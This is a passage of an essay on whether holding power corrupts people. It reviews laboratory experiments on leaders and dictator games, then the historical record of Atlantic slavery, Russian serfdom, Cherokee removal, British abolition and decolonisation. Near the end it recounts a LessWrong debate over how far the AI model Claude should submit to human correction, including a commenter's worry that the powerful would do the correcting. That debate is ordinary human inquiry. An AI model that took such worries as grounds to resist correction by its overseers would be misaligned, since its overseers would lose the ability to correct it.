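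## Whether holding power changes the holder

Behaviour in a dictator game is a good guide to how people would act as rulers only if having power doesn't change them much. Acton thought power tends to corrupt people. If he was right, someone who left a stranger's earnings alone in the laboratory might take them after ten years in office.

However, power can lead to abuse without changing the holder's character. In the model of the band and the farmers, it can do this by removing penalties, ending the need for cooperation or putting bigger prizes within reach. Power then reveals what the holder would always have done in that position. Power changes the holder if it weakens conscience, c, or strengthens the pleasure of dominating others, b. If power only reveals motives, people choosing a leader could identify trustworthy candidates in advance with a realistic enough test, but if it changes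 motives, even candidates who deserved to pass may not stay trustworthy.

For decades, the best-known evidence that power changes people was the Stanford prison experiment of 1971. The psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned student volunteers to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison, and ended the experiment after six days because some guards had become abusive. In 2019 Thibault Le Texier, a French researcher who studied the experiment's archives, reported that the guards had received precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners, and that nobody had told them they were subjects too. Some of them may have been cruel because they thought it was their job, so the experiment can't show what power does by itself.

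### Leaders who broke their own rule

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) gave business students at a Swiss university real control over other students' pay. In the first experiment, they randomly picked 162 of the 478 participants to be leaders. Each leader had one or three anonymous followers in the same room and made a single choice. By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190, with 100 points worth $5.60. Leaders could instead give everyone 210. They could also take 50 extra points for themselves, which cost their followers 60 in total. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and cost their followers 180. Both harmful options reduced the group's total pay.

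| Followers | Options | Estimated chance of a harmful choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39% |
| 3 | 3 | 61% |
| 1 | 4 | 59% |
| 3 | 4 | 78% |

In their second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues tested whether leaders would break a rule they had endorsed themselves. Before anyone knew who would lead, they asked 270 students what a responsible leader would choose. The default got 81% of the votes, the equal split 16% and the harmful option 3%. The researchers announced these results to everyone before the game began.

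The final sample was 240 students, and 168 of them served as leaders for 15 rounds. At first, each leader had one follower. The default option gave the leader 100 points and the follower 70, and the harmful option gave the leader 150 and the follower 10. After five rounds, 72 leaders chosen at random got two more followers. After another five, they also got a harsher option, which gave them 250 points and left each of their three followers with 10. The other 96 leaders kept one follower and the original options throughout.

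Nearly all the leaders had said that a responsible leader would not choose the harmful option. Among those who had said so, 47% of those whose power stayed the same kept to it throughout the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who gained power. Among leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of choosing a harmful option in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39%. Among the others it stayed between 13% and 15%, so repetition alone did not make leaders worse.

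Honesty gave followers only limited protection. Several weeks earlier, the students had filled in a personality questionnaire, and those who scored high on honesty made fewer harmful choices at the start. But as they gained power, their harmful choices increased about as fast as other people's. Across all the leaders, the correlation between honesty and harmful choices was −0.30 in the first stage and −0.22 in the last, so followers would still have done somewhat better under an honest leader.

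### Bigger prizes and smaller injuries

Bendahan and colleagues explain their results by supposing that power makes it less painful to break a norm. In their model, a leader who takes an amount x gets a benefit of

L + lx − θ(p) × max(x − n, 0)

L is what the leader starts with, l is the gain from each unit taken, and n is the most that the social norm allows. The leader feels guilty only about taking more than n. The guilt for each unit above n is θ(p), which falls as p increases. Here p means power, not the chance of a penalty. Suppose each unit taken is worth 1 to the leader. The leader stops at the norm if θ is 1.2, but takes as much as possible if more power lowers θ to 0.8.

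That would be a real change in the holder. But the researchers assumed rather than measured that guilt falls with power, and a leader whose conscience stayed the same could have made the same choices. The original harmful option took 60 points in total from the followers, so a single follower lost all 60, while three followers lost 20 each. The researchers acknowledge that leaders may have felt they were doing less harm to each person.

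Suppose a leader's guilt for each victim is the square of that victim's loss, divided by 60. Taking 60 points from one follower causes guilt of 60, which is more than the gain of 50, so the leader refrains. Taking 20 from each of three followers causes total guilt of only 20, so the leader takes the points. The leader still refuses the harshest option, which would cause guilt of 180 for a gain of 150. The leader breaks the norm only after gaining followers, even though their conscience hasn't changed.

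The extra option may also have affected leaders as it did people in List's taking games, who judged selfishness by the choices available. An option that leaves each follower with 50 points seems less selfish when another would leave them with 10.

Bendahan and colleagues suggest a better test for future research. A leader would keep the same choices over one follower while gaining more followers and options elsewhere. If the leader then treated the first follower worse, neither a larger payoff for the leader nor a smaller loss for the follower could explain it. Another useful test would give people power and then take it away, to see whether they remained more selfish than before. Neither of their experiments did this.

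Another experiment shows how much can change when power merely gives people new options. Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, put American students into anonymous groups of four that shared a pool of $120. For every $3 that a player removed, the player kept only $1 and the other $2 disappeared. The four then divided whatever remained equally. Ordinary players could remove up to $30 each. In some groups, one player moved last, after seeing how much the others had left. A last mover called a boss had the same $30 limit as everyone else, but one called a king could take everything that remained. (The students did not see these titles as part of any story about monarchy; they simply made choices about money.)

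If nobody takes anything, all four players earn $30. A king who takes the whole $120 earns $40, which is $10 more, and the other three lose all $90 they would have earned. Cox and colleagues' figures imply that the average king, moving last, took about $48 of the roughly $70 still in the pool. The other players seem to have expected this, because they left less in the pool than players did in groups without a last mover.

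In a second version, players started with $10 each of their own money and could contribute to a group fund that tripled in value. A king could also take what the others had put in. The possible earnings were the same as in the first version, but kings took only 63 cents on average, while bosses, who could not take from the fund, added $10.62 to it. Cox and colleagues can explain the difference between bosses and kings without supposing that anyone's motives changed, because a king who wants to take from the others can do so, while a boss with the same wish can only refuse to contribute.

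The researchers attribute the difference between the two versions to reciprocity. In their view, kings are less generous to players who take from a shared pool because taking looks greedy, while adding money to a fund looks like giving. Each version had only 19 kings. The researchers doubled the number of these groups after noticing a striking difference, to check that it wasn't due to chance, which makes the significance tests somewhat less reliable.

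### Feeling powerful

Researchers often study power without giving anyone control over anything. They ask people to remember a time when they had power, or show them words about power, and then see how they behave. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants. On average, people in the high-power groups were 0.08 standard deviations less helpful, generous or cooperative than those in the low-power groups, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

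The effects vary widely around this average, so "power has no effect" is a poor summary. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Zhu and colleagues estimated, power makes people less helpful by at least 0.2 standard deviations in about 43% of studies, and more helpful by at least that much in about 34%.

The variation seems to depend partly on whether others can see what people do. Power made people 0.75 standard deviations more helpful when others could see them and 0.37 less helpful when others couldn't, although the second result narrowly missed statistical significance. By Bilén and colleagues' conversion for dictator games, people who felt powerful would give about 19 points more than people who felt powerless if others were watching, and about 9 points less if nobody was.

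The figure for visible behaviour is based on only ten results and may be too high. Four of the ten come from an unpublished work by Yang Chi and a published article by Yang and colleagues. The two experiments in the unpublished work have the same group sizes and proportions of women as the two in the article, so the analysis may have counted the same participants twice. More than a dozen rows of the published table also give a negative effect with an entirely positive confidence interval, which suggests sign errors. However, the pattern has some direct support from Yao Qi and colleagues, who found that people who felt powerful gave more to charity than those who felt powerless when donors' names were public, and less when the names were not.

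This is bad news for weaker parties whose treatment nobody else sees. It only partly fits the accountability view, because an audience can admire or disapprove of a donor without being able to penalize them.

In experiments, feeling powerful may also be a poor substitute for having power. Bendahan and colleagues argue that imagining power differs from holding it, and that participants may guess what the researchers expect. In some preregistered tests, remembering a time when they had power did not even make people feel more powerful. Of the 106 results that Zhu and colleagues combined, 66 came from remembered or imagined power and 29 from assigned roles or the rules of a game. The average effects were similar, at −0.03 and −0.10, but an assigned role doesn't always involve real control either.

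A much larger analysis, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), combined 1,712 results from 269,534 people. It tested a theory proposed in 2003 by the psychologist Dacher Keltner and colleagues. The theory predicts that power makes people pay more attention to rewards, feel better and act with less inhibition, while powerlessness makes them more alert to threats. The results support the theory and suggest that power affects behaviour largely through emotions. But less inhibited people are not necessarily more selfish, because someone who no longer fears offending others may steal from them or speak up for a victim.

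Hadar, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*, found evidence for the more hopeful possibility. They distinguished power (control over others' outcomes) from status (respect from others). In experiments with 824 people, those in high-power roles were more willing than those in high-status roles to help someone or prevent harm even if doing so would hurt their own reputation. In another study, of 150 people, those who felt more powerful gave more in an anonymous dictator game, while those who felt they had more status gave less. The second result is a correlation, so it can't show that power made anyone generous. But it suggests that some of the selfishness people blame on power may come from wanting to protect a reputation.

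### Fear of losing power

Seth Herd's case for secure power depends on the idea that much of power's corrupting effect comes from insecurity. *The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) tested a version of this idea in five experiments. Leaders could direct a group's work, evaluate its members and give or withhold rewards. Some learned that their position was permanent, and others learned that they could lose it. A comparison group shared authority equally.

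Maner and Mead found that leaders usually did what was good for the group. The exceptions were leaders who had a strong desire to dominate and could lose their position. They withheld useful information, excluded a highly skilled member and kept a capable one from having any influence. They stopped doing this when the group competed against a rival group, presumably because they then needed their best people. In *Dominance and Prestige*, Maner and Case (2016) describe the hypothesis behind this research as a challenge to the saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely, since it implies that unstable power may corrupt more.

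Wilson's *Why Groups Fail* describes later experiments by Charleen Case and Jon Maner in which leaders undermined their groups' cohesion. These provide some further support, but Maner also ran the original studies, so they are not an independent replication.

The experiments support Herd on one point, that fear of losing power can make some leaders treat capable subordinates badly. They don't show that secure leaders treat people fairly when they could gain by mistreating them. Maner and Case explain that leaders with permanent positions could help the group without risking their rank, so they gave up little by behaving well.

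The leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' experiments did face such a conflict, and their power was secure while the game lasted. No follower could remove them, punish them or find out who they were. Most of those with the greatest power still made harmful choices. The kings in the common-pool game were just as safe. Insecurity therefore can't be the only cause of abuse. Herd could reply, though, that these students wanted the money and that a ruler who already had everything would not.

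### Who resists

Studies have found that power affects people differently, which is a reason to choose leaders for their character. DeCelles and colleagues (2012), as reported by Bendahan and colleagues, found that people with a weak moral identity, who don't see being moral as central to who they are, were more likely to act selfishly when given power. Serena Chen and colleagues had found something similar in 2001 among people who approach relationships as exchanges rather than responding to what others need. Both findings suggest that power partly reveals what people are already like.

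They are hard to reconcile with the finding that honest leaders got worse about as fast as others. One possible reason is that honesty on a questionnaire differs from moral identity. Another is that the experiment was too small to detect a modest protective effect.

The result for testosterone was clearer. Gaining power increased harmful choices more than twice as much among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low testosterone. Mead, Baumeister and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Power Increases the Socially Toxic Component of Narcissism* (2018). They told some participants that they would be the boss of a group task and decide how to divide the rewards. This increased the stated willingness of people with high testosterone to misuse power, for example by taking credit for a subordinate's ideas, but had no such effect on people with low testosterone.

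The two studies agree less closely than this suggests. Mead and colleagues compared men's testosterone with other men's and women's with other women's, while Bendahan and colleagues used absolute levels, which were about five times higher in men. The same woman could therefore count as high in one study and low in the other. Mead and colleagues also measured only what people said they would do, since the group task never took place. In the experiment with real money, gaining power led even leaders with low testosterone to make more harmful choices, so choosing leaders with low testosterone would have reduced the problem but not eliminated it.

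## What happened when exploiting the weak paid

History provides a much harder test of ordinary morality than a laboratory can, although the conditions were uncontrolled. Slaveholders held power for life and could get rich from a plantation, while people in an experiment might hold power for an hour and take a few dollars. In Atlantic slavery, Russian serfdom and the seizure of Native American land, the stronger side gained a great deal by taking, and large numbers of ordinary people took part.

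### Atlantic slavery

SlaveVoyages (2008), a database that now covers more than 36,000 voyages, estimates that about 12.5 million captives left Africa for the Americas and 10.7 million arrived. Roughly one in seven died during the crossing. According to the database's introductory essay, just over two centuries ago, Europeans who thought about this trade at all saw no moral difference between shipping Africans and shipping textiles or wheat.

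The laws of colonial Virginia removed the restraints on owners one at a time. The American Social History Project's *Colonial Virginia Laws on Slavery and Servitude (1639-1705)* reprints an act of 1669 under which a master who killed a slave while punishing resistance committed no felony. The legislators reasoned that no man would destroy his own estate on purpose. In the earlier model's terms, they dropped the penalty and relied on the owner's need for the slave's labour. In 1705 the legislature let anyone kill a runaway who stayed out, and had the public pay the owner for the loss. The owner then lost little by the death, so only conscience remained to restrain him. From 1691, an owner whose conscience led him to free a slave also had to pay for that person's passage out of Virginia within six months.

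A North Carolina case gives a rare view of what individuals thought. In 1829 John Mann, a poor white man who had hired an enslaved woman called Lydia from her owner, shot her as she ran from a whipping. The North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources' *State v. Mann (A-94)* (2023) describes how a local jury convicted him of assault and how the state supreme court then overturned the verdict. Mann's fine had been five dollars. The jurors may have felt for Lydia, but they may also have been protecting her owner's property, since the trial judge had told them that Mann could be guilty because he had only hired her.

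Thomas Ruffin's opinion for the supreme court in *State v. Mann* (1829) is franker than most defences of slavery. He held that people who work entirely for someone else's profit will obey only if their master's power over their bodies is absolute. He added that "as a principle of moral right, every person in his retirement must repudiate it", but still ruled for Mann. Ruffin expected the owner's financial interest, the affection between people who grew up together, the disapproval of neighbours and a few statutes to keep slaves reasonably safe. But he also admitted that masters generally took revenge with impunity because they did it in private. Ruffin owned slaves himself, so he had a stake in the rule.

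Slaveholding was too common for unusual cruelty to explain it. Jacobson (2017), in *Viral post gets it wrong about extent of slavery in 1860*, reports historian Joseph Glatthaar's calculation that 24.9% of households in the slave states owned slaves in 1860. In Mississippi 49% of families did, and many white Southerners who owned no slaves rented them from slaveholders. Even if 1% of Mississippi families were unusually cruel and all of them owned slaves, they would have made up only about 2% of slave-owning families.

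In 1782 Virginia made it much easier for owners to free their slaves, and it didn't tighten the rules again until 1806. Owners could have acted on any doubts they had about slavery during those 24 years, but the great majority kept their slaves. Some did free people on a large scale, such as Robert Carter, who in 1791 began freeing more than 450. Yet the 1810 census counted about 31,000 free black people in the state and 393,000 slaves, which was 100,000 more slaves than in 1790. Many of the 31,000 had been born free, so owners had freed fewer people than that figure suggests.

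### Russian serfdom

Most Russian serfs looked like their owners, spoke the same language and belonged to the same church. Kolchin's *Unfree Labor*, which compares serfdom with American slavery, argues that serfs nevertheless became indistinguishable from slaves in most respects. By the late 1850s nobles owned about 23 million serfs, roughly a third of the population.

A Russian law code of 1649 tied serfs permanently to their lords' estates. In 1760 the government allowed lords to banish serfs to Siberia and to count each exile as one of the recruits they owed the army, so a lord could get rid of a troublesome man and owe one fewer recruit. In 1767 Catherine the Great made it a crime for serfs to petition her against their owners. The state sometimes punished extreme cruelty. In 1768 it imprisoned the noblewoman Darya Saltykova for life for killing 38 people, mostly women who worked in her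 house. But officials had ignored her serfs' complaints for years while she went on killing, and the kind of petition that finally exposed her was illegal by the time she was sentenced.

Russia provides a test similar to Virginia's. From 1803, a lord could free his serfs and give them land, usually in return for payment. Over the next half century, lords freed fewer than 2% of serfs this way.

Serfdom was profitable for the lords even though it made Russia poorer. *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (Markevich and Zhuravskaya, 2018) found that farm productivity, industrial output and peasants' nutrition all improved substantially after emancipation in 1861. One likely reason is that serfs had little incentive to grow more when they could expect the lord to demand more if they did. In a 2017 draft, Markevich and Zhuravskaya estimated that freeing the serfs in 1820 would have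 made Russia about 50% richer by 1913.

Serfdom could reduce the total harvest and still leave the lord better off. In an invented example, serfs on an estate grow 100 sacks of grain, and the lord takes 50. As free tenants they would grow 120 but pay only 30 in rent. The lord would lose 20 sacks, so he opposes freeing them, even though the estate would produce 20 more. The peasants would gain 40, more than enough to compensate him. Something like this happened in Russia. In 1856, just after the country lost the Crimean War, Tsar Alexander II told the nobles that it would be better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below. The settlement of 1861 compensated the lords for the land that the peasants received, and charged the peasants for it over 49 years.

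### The seizure of Native American land

The historian Claudio Saunt estimates that the United States took more than 1.5 billion acres from Native peoples between 1776 and 1887. In 1823 Chief Justice John Marshall ruled that Native peoples could occupy their land but could sell it only to the government. Like Ruffin, he kept his moral opinions separate from his ruling, writing that "Conquest gives a title which the Courts of the conqueror cannot deny," whatever individuals might think about its justice.

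Prospectors found gold on Cherokee land in Georgia in the late 1820s, and the state soon barred Cherokees from testifying in most cases that involved white people. A settler who robbed a Cherokee then had little to fear unless another white person complained. When the Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, the state ignored the ruling.

That same year, Georgia gave the land away by lottery while the Cherokees were still living on it. The economists Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie, who have studied the winners, report that almost every eligible white man in the state entered. The entrants were therefore an unusually good sample of ordinary people. Staying out would not have saved any Cherokee farm, because another entrant would have won it, which probably made it easier to enter with a clear conscience. In 1838 soldiers forced out about 16,000 Cherokees,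 and around 4,000 died in the camps or on the way west.

Many Americans objected to Indian removal. Northern churches and women's groups petitioned against it, and the Indian Removal Act of 1830 passed the House of Representatives by only 102 votes to 97. Opposition was strongest in New England, where settlers had taken most of the land long before, so people could condemn the policy without giving up their own farms. Southern states also had extra House seats because the Constitution counted three-fifths of their slaves, and the number of those seats was far larger than the five-vote margin.

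By the time President Andrew Jackson said that removal would protect the Cherokees and give them time to become civilised, they had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, and some of them owned slaves. They lost their land even though they had adopted much of what white Americans said they lacked.

### Greed, cruelty and indifference

Seth Herd explains serfdom by lords' desire for wealth they could get only from other people's labour. His explanation also fits the American cases, where hatred of Africans did not create the labour shortage. *The Lash and the Knout* (New York Review of Books, 1987) describes how English settlers turned increasingly to enslaved Africans when indentured servants from Europe could no longer supply enough labour.

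Owners used cruelty mostly to control their slaves. Virginia's act of 1705 let county courts cut off a captured runaway's limbs, with the stated aim of terrifying other slaves. Ruffin's argument implies that even a kind owner had to use threats, because people who gain nothing from their work won't do it otherwise. An owner could whip less than the neighbours did, but one who gave up force altogether would soon have had no slaves. Some owners enjoyed cruelty, as Saltykova apparently did. Removing every such owner would have spared many people great suffering, but it would not have ended slavery.

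Far more people profited without seeing any violence. When Britain freed its slaves, it paid their owners. Young (2026), in *Unconscious Stipendiaries of This Wicked System*, finds that about 40% of the 47,000 recorded claimants were women. Many of these women lived in Britain on annuities or trusts and wrote about their "West India property" without mentioning the people who worked on it. Mary Chandler, who died in 1833, had put about £20,000 from her Caribbean estates into safe annuities. Ann Newell of Southampton was evidently fond of a woman called Kitty Hull, whom she freed in her will and left £10 a year. The same will left Newell's daughter a lifetime's income from a Jamaican plantation and its slaves.

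The clergy behaved much like other investors. Church Times' *Clergy gained compensation equivalent to £46 million today, at abolition of slavery* (2020) reports that researchers found 96 Anglican priests among those compensated. These owners could have found out more, as could the dictator-game players who left a button unclicked to avoid learning what their choice did to someone else. But many claimants had more at stake than the dollar those players were protecting, because slavery paid their household bills.

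So the perpetrators mostly had average human ethics, at least for their time and place. The average may have been lower then, but they loved their children, gave to charity and thought of themselves as decent. They had also grown up among people who saw nothing wrong with bondage. According to The New York Review of Books, hardly anyone in Russia or America in the mid-eighteenth century thought it wrong to live off forced labour. A definition of average ethics that excludes these people would be of little use to a weaker party, who has to deal with the average person of the day.

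### Whether the beliefs came first

People who exploit others usually have a justification for it. One view is that their interests shape the justification, and some striking historical evidence supports this. English colonists had often justified slavery by saying that Africans were heathens. When slaves began to convert, Virginia passed an act in 1667 declaring that baptism did not free anyone, so converts remained slaves even though the original justification no longer applied to them. The act's stated purpose was to let masters spread Christianity more carefully, without worrying that baptism would free their slaves.

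British defenders of slavery later changed their argument in much the same way. By the end of the 1820s, they had stopped claiming that Africans could not improve and begun to claim that slavery was improving them, according to Australian Book Review's summary of the historian Catherine Hall's findings. The two claims nearly contradict each other, but both supported keeping Africans enslaved. In Virginia, black and white labourers mixed socially in the early years. Milestone Documents' *Virginia's Act III* describes how contempt for black people then gradually hardened as the colony came to depend on slavery.

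Russia is a good check, because there was no obvious racial difference between lords and serfs. *Russian & American Defenses of Servitude*, a summary of a 1980 article by Kolchin, notes that Russian nobles still claimed serfs were inferior by nature, though they developed the idea less fully than American slaveholders did. Kolchin argues that this was because emancipation threatened the slaveholders' whole way of life but only the nobles' income. If he is right, people work harder to justify exploitation when they have more to lose from ending it.

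The historian David Eltis has argued that self-interest can't fully explain why Europeans enslaved Africans. He thinks enslaving European convicts and vagrants would have been cheaper than buying captives in Africa, but Europeans refused because they already believed that other Europeans could never be slaves. Their morality protected even powerless Europeans when exploiting them would have been profitable. But it covered only people they counted as their own, and they had a strong financial motive to keep Africans out of that group.

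### What Britain gave up

British abolition is the strongest evidence that morality can protect weaker parties even when exploiting them pays. Around 1805, British ships carried about half of the slaves crossing the Atlantic, and British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and passed an act to free the empire's slaves in 1833. Britain also spent sixty years bribing and bullying other countries into ending their slave trade.

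Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimated what this cost the British between 1808 and 1867.

| Source of loss | Share of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Naval, legal and diplomatic costs | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
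| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |

They give the total as 1.78% a year, but the rows add up to 1.95%. The gap is exactly the amount for exports to West Africa, so they may have left that item out to avoid counting the same goods twice. Both figures are large compared with the 0.23% of national income that rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. Around 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, most of them from disease.

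Nearly all of the cost was income that Britain stopped earning. Spending on the navy, diplomacy and the courts came to only 0.05%. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on how British trade would have grown if slaving had continued. But the lost income makes the case more relevant to whether strong people will give up what they can gain by taking.

Parliament kept up that spending even when it achieved little. The patrols freed about 150,000 people, while slavers shipped about 525,000 a decade until 1850. At its peak, the campaign used more than 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet. The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied the votes on whether to end the patrols. They found that ideology best explained support for the patrols, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025).

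The people Britain freed did not get full justice. All £20 million of the compensation went to slave owners. *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (2022), a Bank of England paper, explains that the law also let owners make freed people work for them without pay for up to six more years, although public pressure ended this in 1838. Most abolitionists had opposed the compensation because they believed nobody could own a person. But Parliament was full of property owners, and it did not want to set a precedent for taking property without payment.

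The public's willingness to pay also had limits. Until 1846, import duties protected sugar from the British colonies against cheaper slave-grown sugar from elsewhere. These duties cost British consumers at least £5 million a year, and Parliament made them equal after free traders organised a mass campaign. Britain was then buying slave-grown sugar while sending warships to stop the slavers who supplied the labour. Sugar production in Brazil and Cuba rose dramatically, and by the late 1840s slave exports from West Africa had climbed to more than 78,000 a year.

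### The argument over decline

Abolition would be much weaker evidence of conscience if slavery had already been failing. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the sugar islands were in decline and that ending slavery suited British capitalism. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had destroyed a thriving business. The British West Indies' share of British overseas trade peaked at 21% in 1803–07, as Parliament was voting on abolition, and sugar production reached a record in 1805.

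Kaufmann and Pape consider Williams's thesis discredited. By their figures, the West Indian decline that he used to explain abolition mostly came after Britain ended its slave trade. Over the next 35 years, British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly a quarter, while production in rival slave economies more than tripled. The Victorian Web quotes the historian Howard Temperley, who similarly held that Britain would have served its interests best by expanding the slave trade.

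But a record harvest does not prove that planters were making money. Selwyn Carrington and other historians have defended a version of the decline thesis, pointing out that too much sugar drove down prices and left many planters in debt by 1807. Planters with unsold sugar had less reason to fight for more slaves. That may have weakened the opposition to abolition, but it doesn't explain why hundreds of thousands of people with no plantations demanded it, let alone why Britain kept paying for another sixty years. Drescher is more persuasive about 1807, and Williams about 1833, when the planters had become much weaker, partly because of abolition itself.

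### Why Parliament acted

According to Kaufmann and Pape, most Britons already thought slavery wrong by the middle of the eighteenth century, and until the 1780s almost nobody did anything about it. Campaigners changed that. In 1791–92 they collected about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly 20% of the adult men in the country, and in 1833 nearly 1.5 million. Some of those who signed expected to pay for it. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the trade although they thought that they would lose exports to Africa. Liverpool, the centre of the slave trade, even replaced a leading defender of slavery in Parliament with an abolitionist in 1806. (The defender, Banastre Tarleton, won his seat back a year later.)

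The core of the movement came from Protestant Dissenters, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, who worshipped outside the established Church. Kaufmann and Pape argue that concern for Africans was only part of their motive. The Dissenters saw the planters, the bishops and the aristocracy as one corrupt system, which oppressed them as well. Many also believed God would punish England for slavery, and some thought the punishment had begun with the loss of the American colonies.

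This fear of divine punishment makes abolition a less clean test of conscience than it seems, because people who expect God to ruin their country do not believe they can exploit others with impunity. But fear cannot be the whole motive, since abolitionists had to think slavery was wrong before they could expect God to punish it. Reading the Bible does not by itself explain that belief, because the planters had read it too.

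This feeling became policy because politicians needed the votes of people who shared it. Before 1832, about thirty members of the House of Commons were firmly committed to abolition on religious grounds. An electoral reform then made Dissenters about 21% of the electorate, and from 1835 to 1857 the gap between the two main parties was only 4 to 16 percentage points. When the gap was 4 points, one Dissenter in ten could reverse the result by switching sides. At 16 points, it took about two in five. Even politicians who did not care about slaves therefore had good reason to heed voters who did. Candidates felt the same pressure even earlier. ECPPEC's *Slavery, Abolition & Black Voters* quotes an election handbill in which the committee of a Yorkshire candidate, who was reputed to favour the slave trade, promised that he would oppose any attempt to bring it back.

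Enslaved people also fought for themselves. Harris reports that captives rebelled on at least 10% of voyages. They seldom won, but traders had to hire larger crews, and by some estimates the added expense kept about a million people from being shipped. In 1831 slaves in Jamaica revolted. The planters' militias killed hundreds of black people and burned Methodist and Baptist chapels, which outraged the British voters who belonged to those churches. Hirsch (2020), in *The myth of Britain's 'clean break' with slavery*, argues that black campaigners won the act of 1833 and that official benevolence had little to do with it.

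Hirsch is right that the government didn't act out of kindness. It is harder to say how much the revolts would have achieved alone. In Haiti, rebels defeated the French and freed themselves, as the equality view would predict. Jamaica's rebels lost, and the planters could have gone on for years if London had kept supporting them. But the revolt made slavery harder to maintain and showed people in Britain how the planters kept order. The accountability view fits this best, because slaves who could not punish their owners won over people who could. This worked only because those people had consciences to appeal to.

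Kaufmann and Pape are more pessimistic. They suspect that almost no society cares enough about foreigners to make large sacrifices purely for their sake, and that such efforts succeed when they are part of a programme for reform at home.

### Why the empires left

European countries gave up most of their colonies between 1945 and 1975. The LessWrong author who wondered whether civilised people had improved cited the confiscation of land in Algeria as something they no longer do. This example is weak evidence of moral improvement, because France left Algeria in 1962 only after almost eight years of war in which hundreds of thousands of Algerians died.

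Falling profits don't fully explain why Britain and France gave up their colonies. In 1957 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, asked his officials for something like a profit and loss account for each colony. They reported that the economic arguments were evenly balanced and unlikely to decide the matter. Britain was therefore not simply keeping whatever made money, though colonies that barely broke even were obviously easier to leave. France left Algeria even though prospectors had found oil in the Sahara in 1956.

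Resistance made a large difference. France, Portugal and the Netherlands all fought long wars to keep colonies and gave up when the wars became too expensive or too unpopular. Portugal gave up only after a coup in 1974 by officers who were tired of fighting. But Britain and France let many African colonies go without a major war, having seen how damaging one would be.

The political scientist Neta Crawford gives more weight to opinion. She argues that ethical arguments had slowly made colonialism harder to justify, first its brutal practices and then foreign rule itself. In 1960 the United Nations General Assembly called for an end to colonialism by 89 votes to none, with the colonial powers abstaining. A century earlier they would not have been embarrassed to defend it. In January 1961 about three-quarters of voters in a French referendum supported self-determination for Algeria, though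 by then many of them probably cared more about getting their sons home than about justice for Algerians.

These causes are hard to separate because they reinforced each other. A government will risk fewer soldiers' lives for a colony that earns little, and a public that doubts its right to rule will accept fewer losses. Public opinion did much less for colonised people who could not resist. Settlers stayed in the United States and Australia, where they had come to outnumber the original inhabitants.

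### Using these cases as analogies

Abuse leaves more records than restraint does, which makes the strong look worse than they are. Choosing British abolition creates the opposite bias, because Kaufmann and Pape picked it as the most expensive moral effort they could find in modern international history, and they knew of no other case that clearly qualified. The case shows that a country can stop exploiting people at great expense, but not that countries usually do. In Virginia after 1782 and Russia after 1803, conscience seldom prevailed. These two cases are better guides to how often it does, because they include every owner who could have freed someone, whether or not that owner is remembered today.

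An analogy should also match the real case on whether the weaker side had allies among the strong. Those allies mostly had little to lose. New Englanders opposed Cherokee removal, and British abolitionists gave up perhaps 2% of their income, while planters who stood to lose everything fought abolition to the end and had to be compensated. Allies also needed the power to change policy, as Dissenters did when they could swing elections and the tsar did when he could overrule his nobles. If the people who profit hold all the power, a sympathetic minority can do little except refuse its own share of the profits.

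The last thing to compare is time.

| Case | Began | Ended | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery by birth in Virginia law | 1662 | 1865 | 203 |
| Serfs tied permanently to estates | 1649 | 1861 | 212 |
| Slavery in English and British Jamaica | 1655 | 1838 | 183 |
| French rule in Algeria | 1830 | 1962 | 132 |

At 25 years to a generation, about eight generations of Virginians lived under slavery before it ended. People today can reasonably find it encouraging that morality improved, but the improvement came more than a century too late for a person born into slavery in 1700. In some cases it never restored what people had lost. The commission that the United States set up in 1946 to hear Native peoples' claims for stolen land could award money but could not return any of the land.

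## How the strong treat those they neither need nor fear

Slaves, serfs and Cherokee farmers all had labour or land that the stronger side wanted. The strong are less tempted to mistreat people with nothing worth taking, but such people also have nothing to bargain with. LessWrong members argued about them in the comments on *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution*, a 2026 post that asks how far the AI model Claude should submit to human correction. The commenter cousin_it objected that the powerful would be the ones doing the correcting, and that history shows what happens to the powerless once the powerful don't need them.

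The post's author, whom the others call Zack, replied that the powerful already keep alive many people they don't need. Governments pay for welfare, feed and house prisoners, and hear their appeals "when bullets are so much cheaper". Zack added that vote-buying can't explain this, because felons can't vote. (Many American states restore the vote on release.) cousin_it answered that the powerful still need the powerless as workers and soldiers. Zack replied that the examples were people who do neither job.

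Another commenter's better answer was that voters decide these things. They support welfare partly out of sympathy and partly as insurance, because they might need it themselves. Voters who want insurance will pay to protect anyone whose position they might one day be in, such as a disabled neighbour, but not foreigners, remote tribes or chickens. Sympathy should extend at least somewhat further.

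### People who cannot work or fight

Government spending supports Zack's view. In 2021 the mostly rich countries of the OECD spent an average of about 1.8% of GDP on long-term care, and the Netherlands spent more than 4%. Each federal prisoner costs the United States about $44,000 a year. The United States held more than a million people in prison in 2025 and executed fewer than fifty. People born with severe disabilities, whom Gauthier placed outside a morality of mutual benefit, receive care for life in most rich countries.

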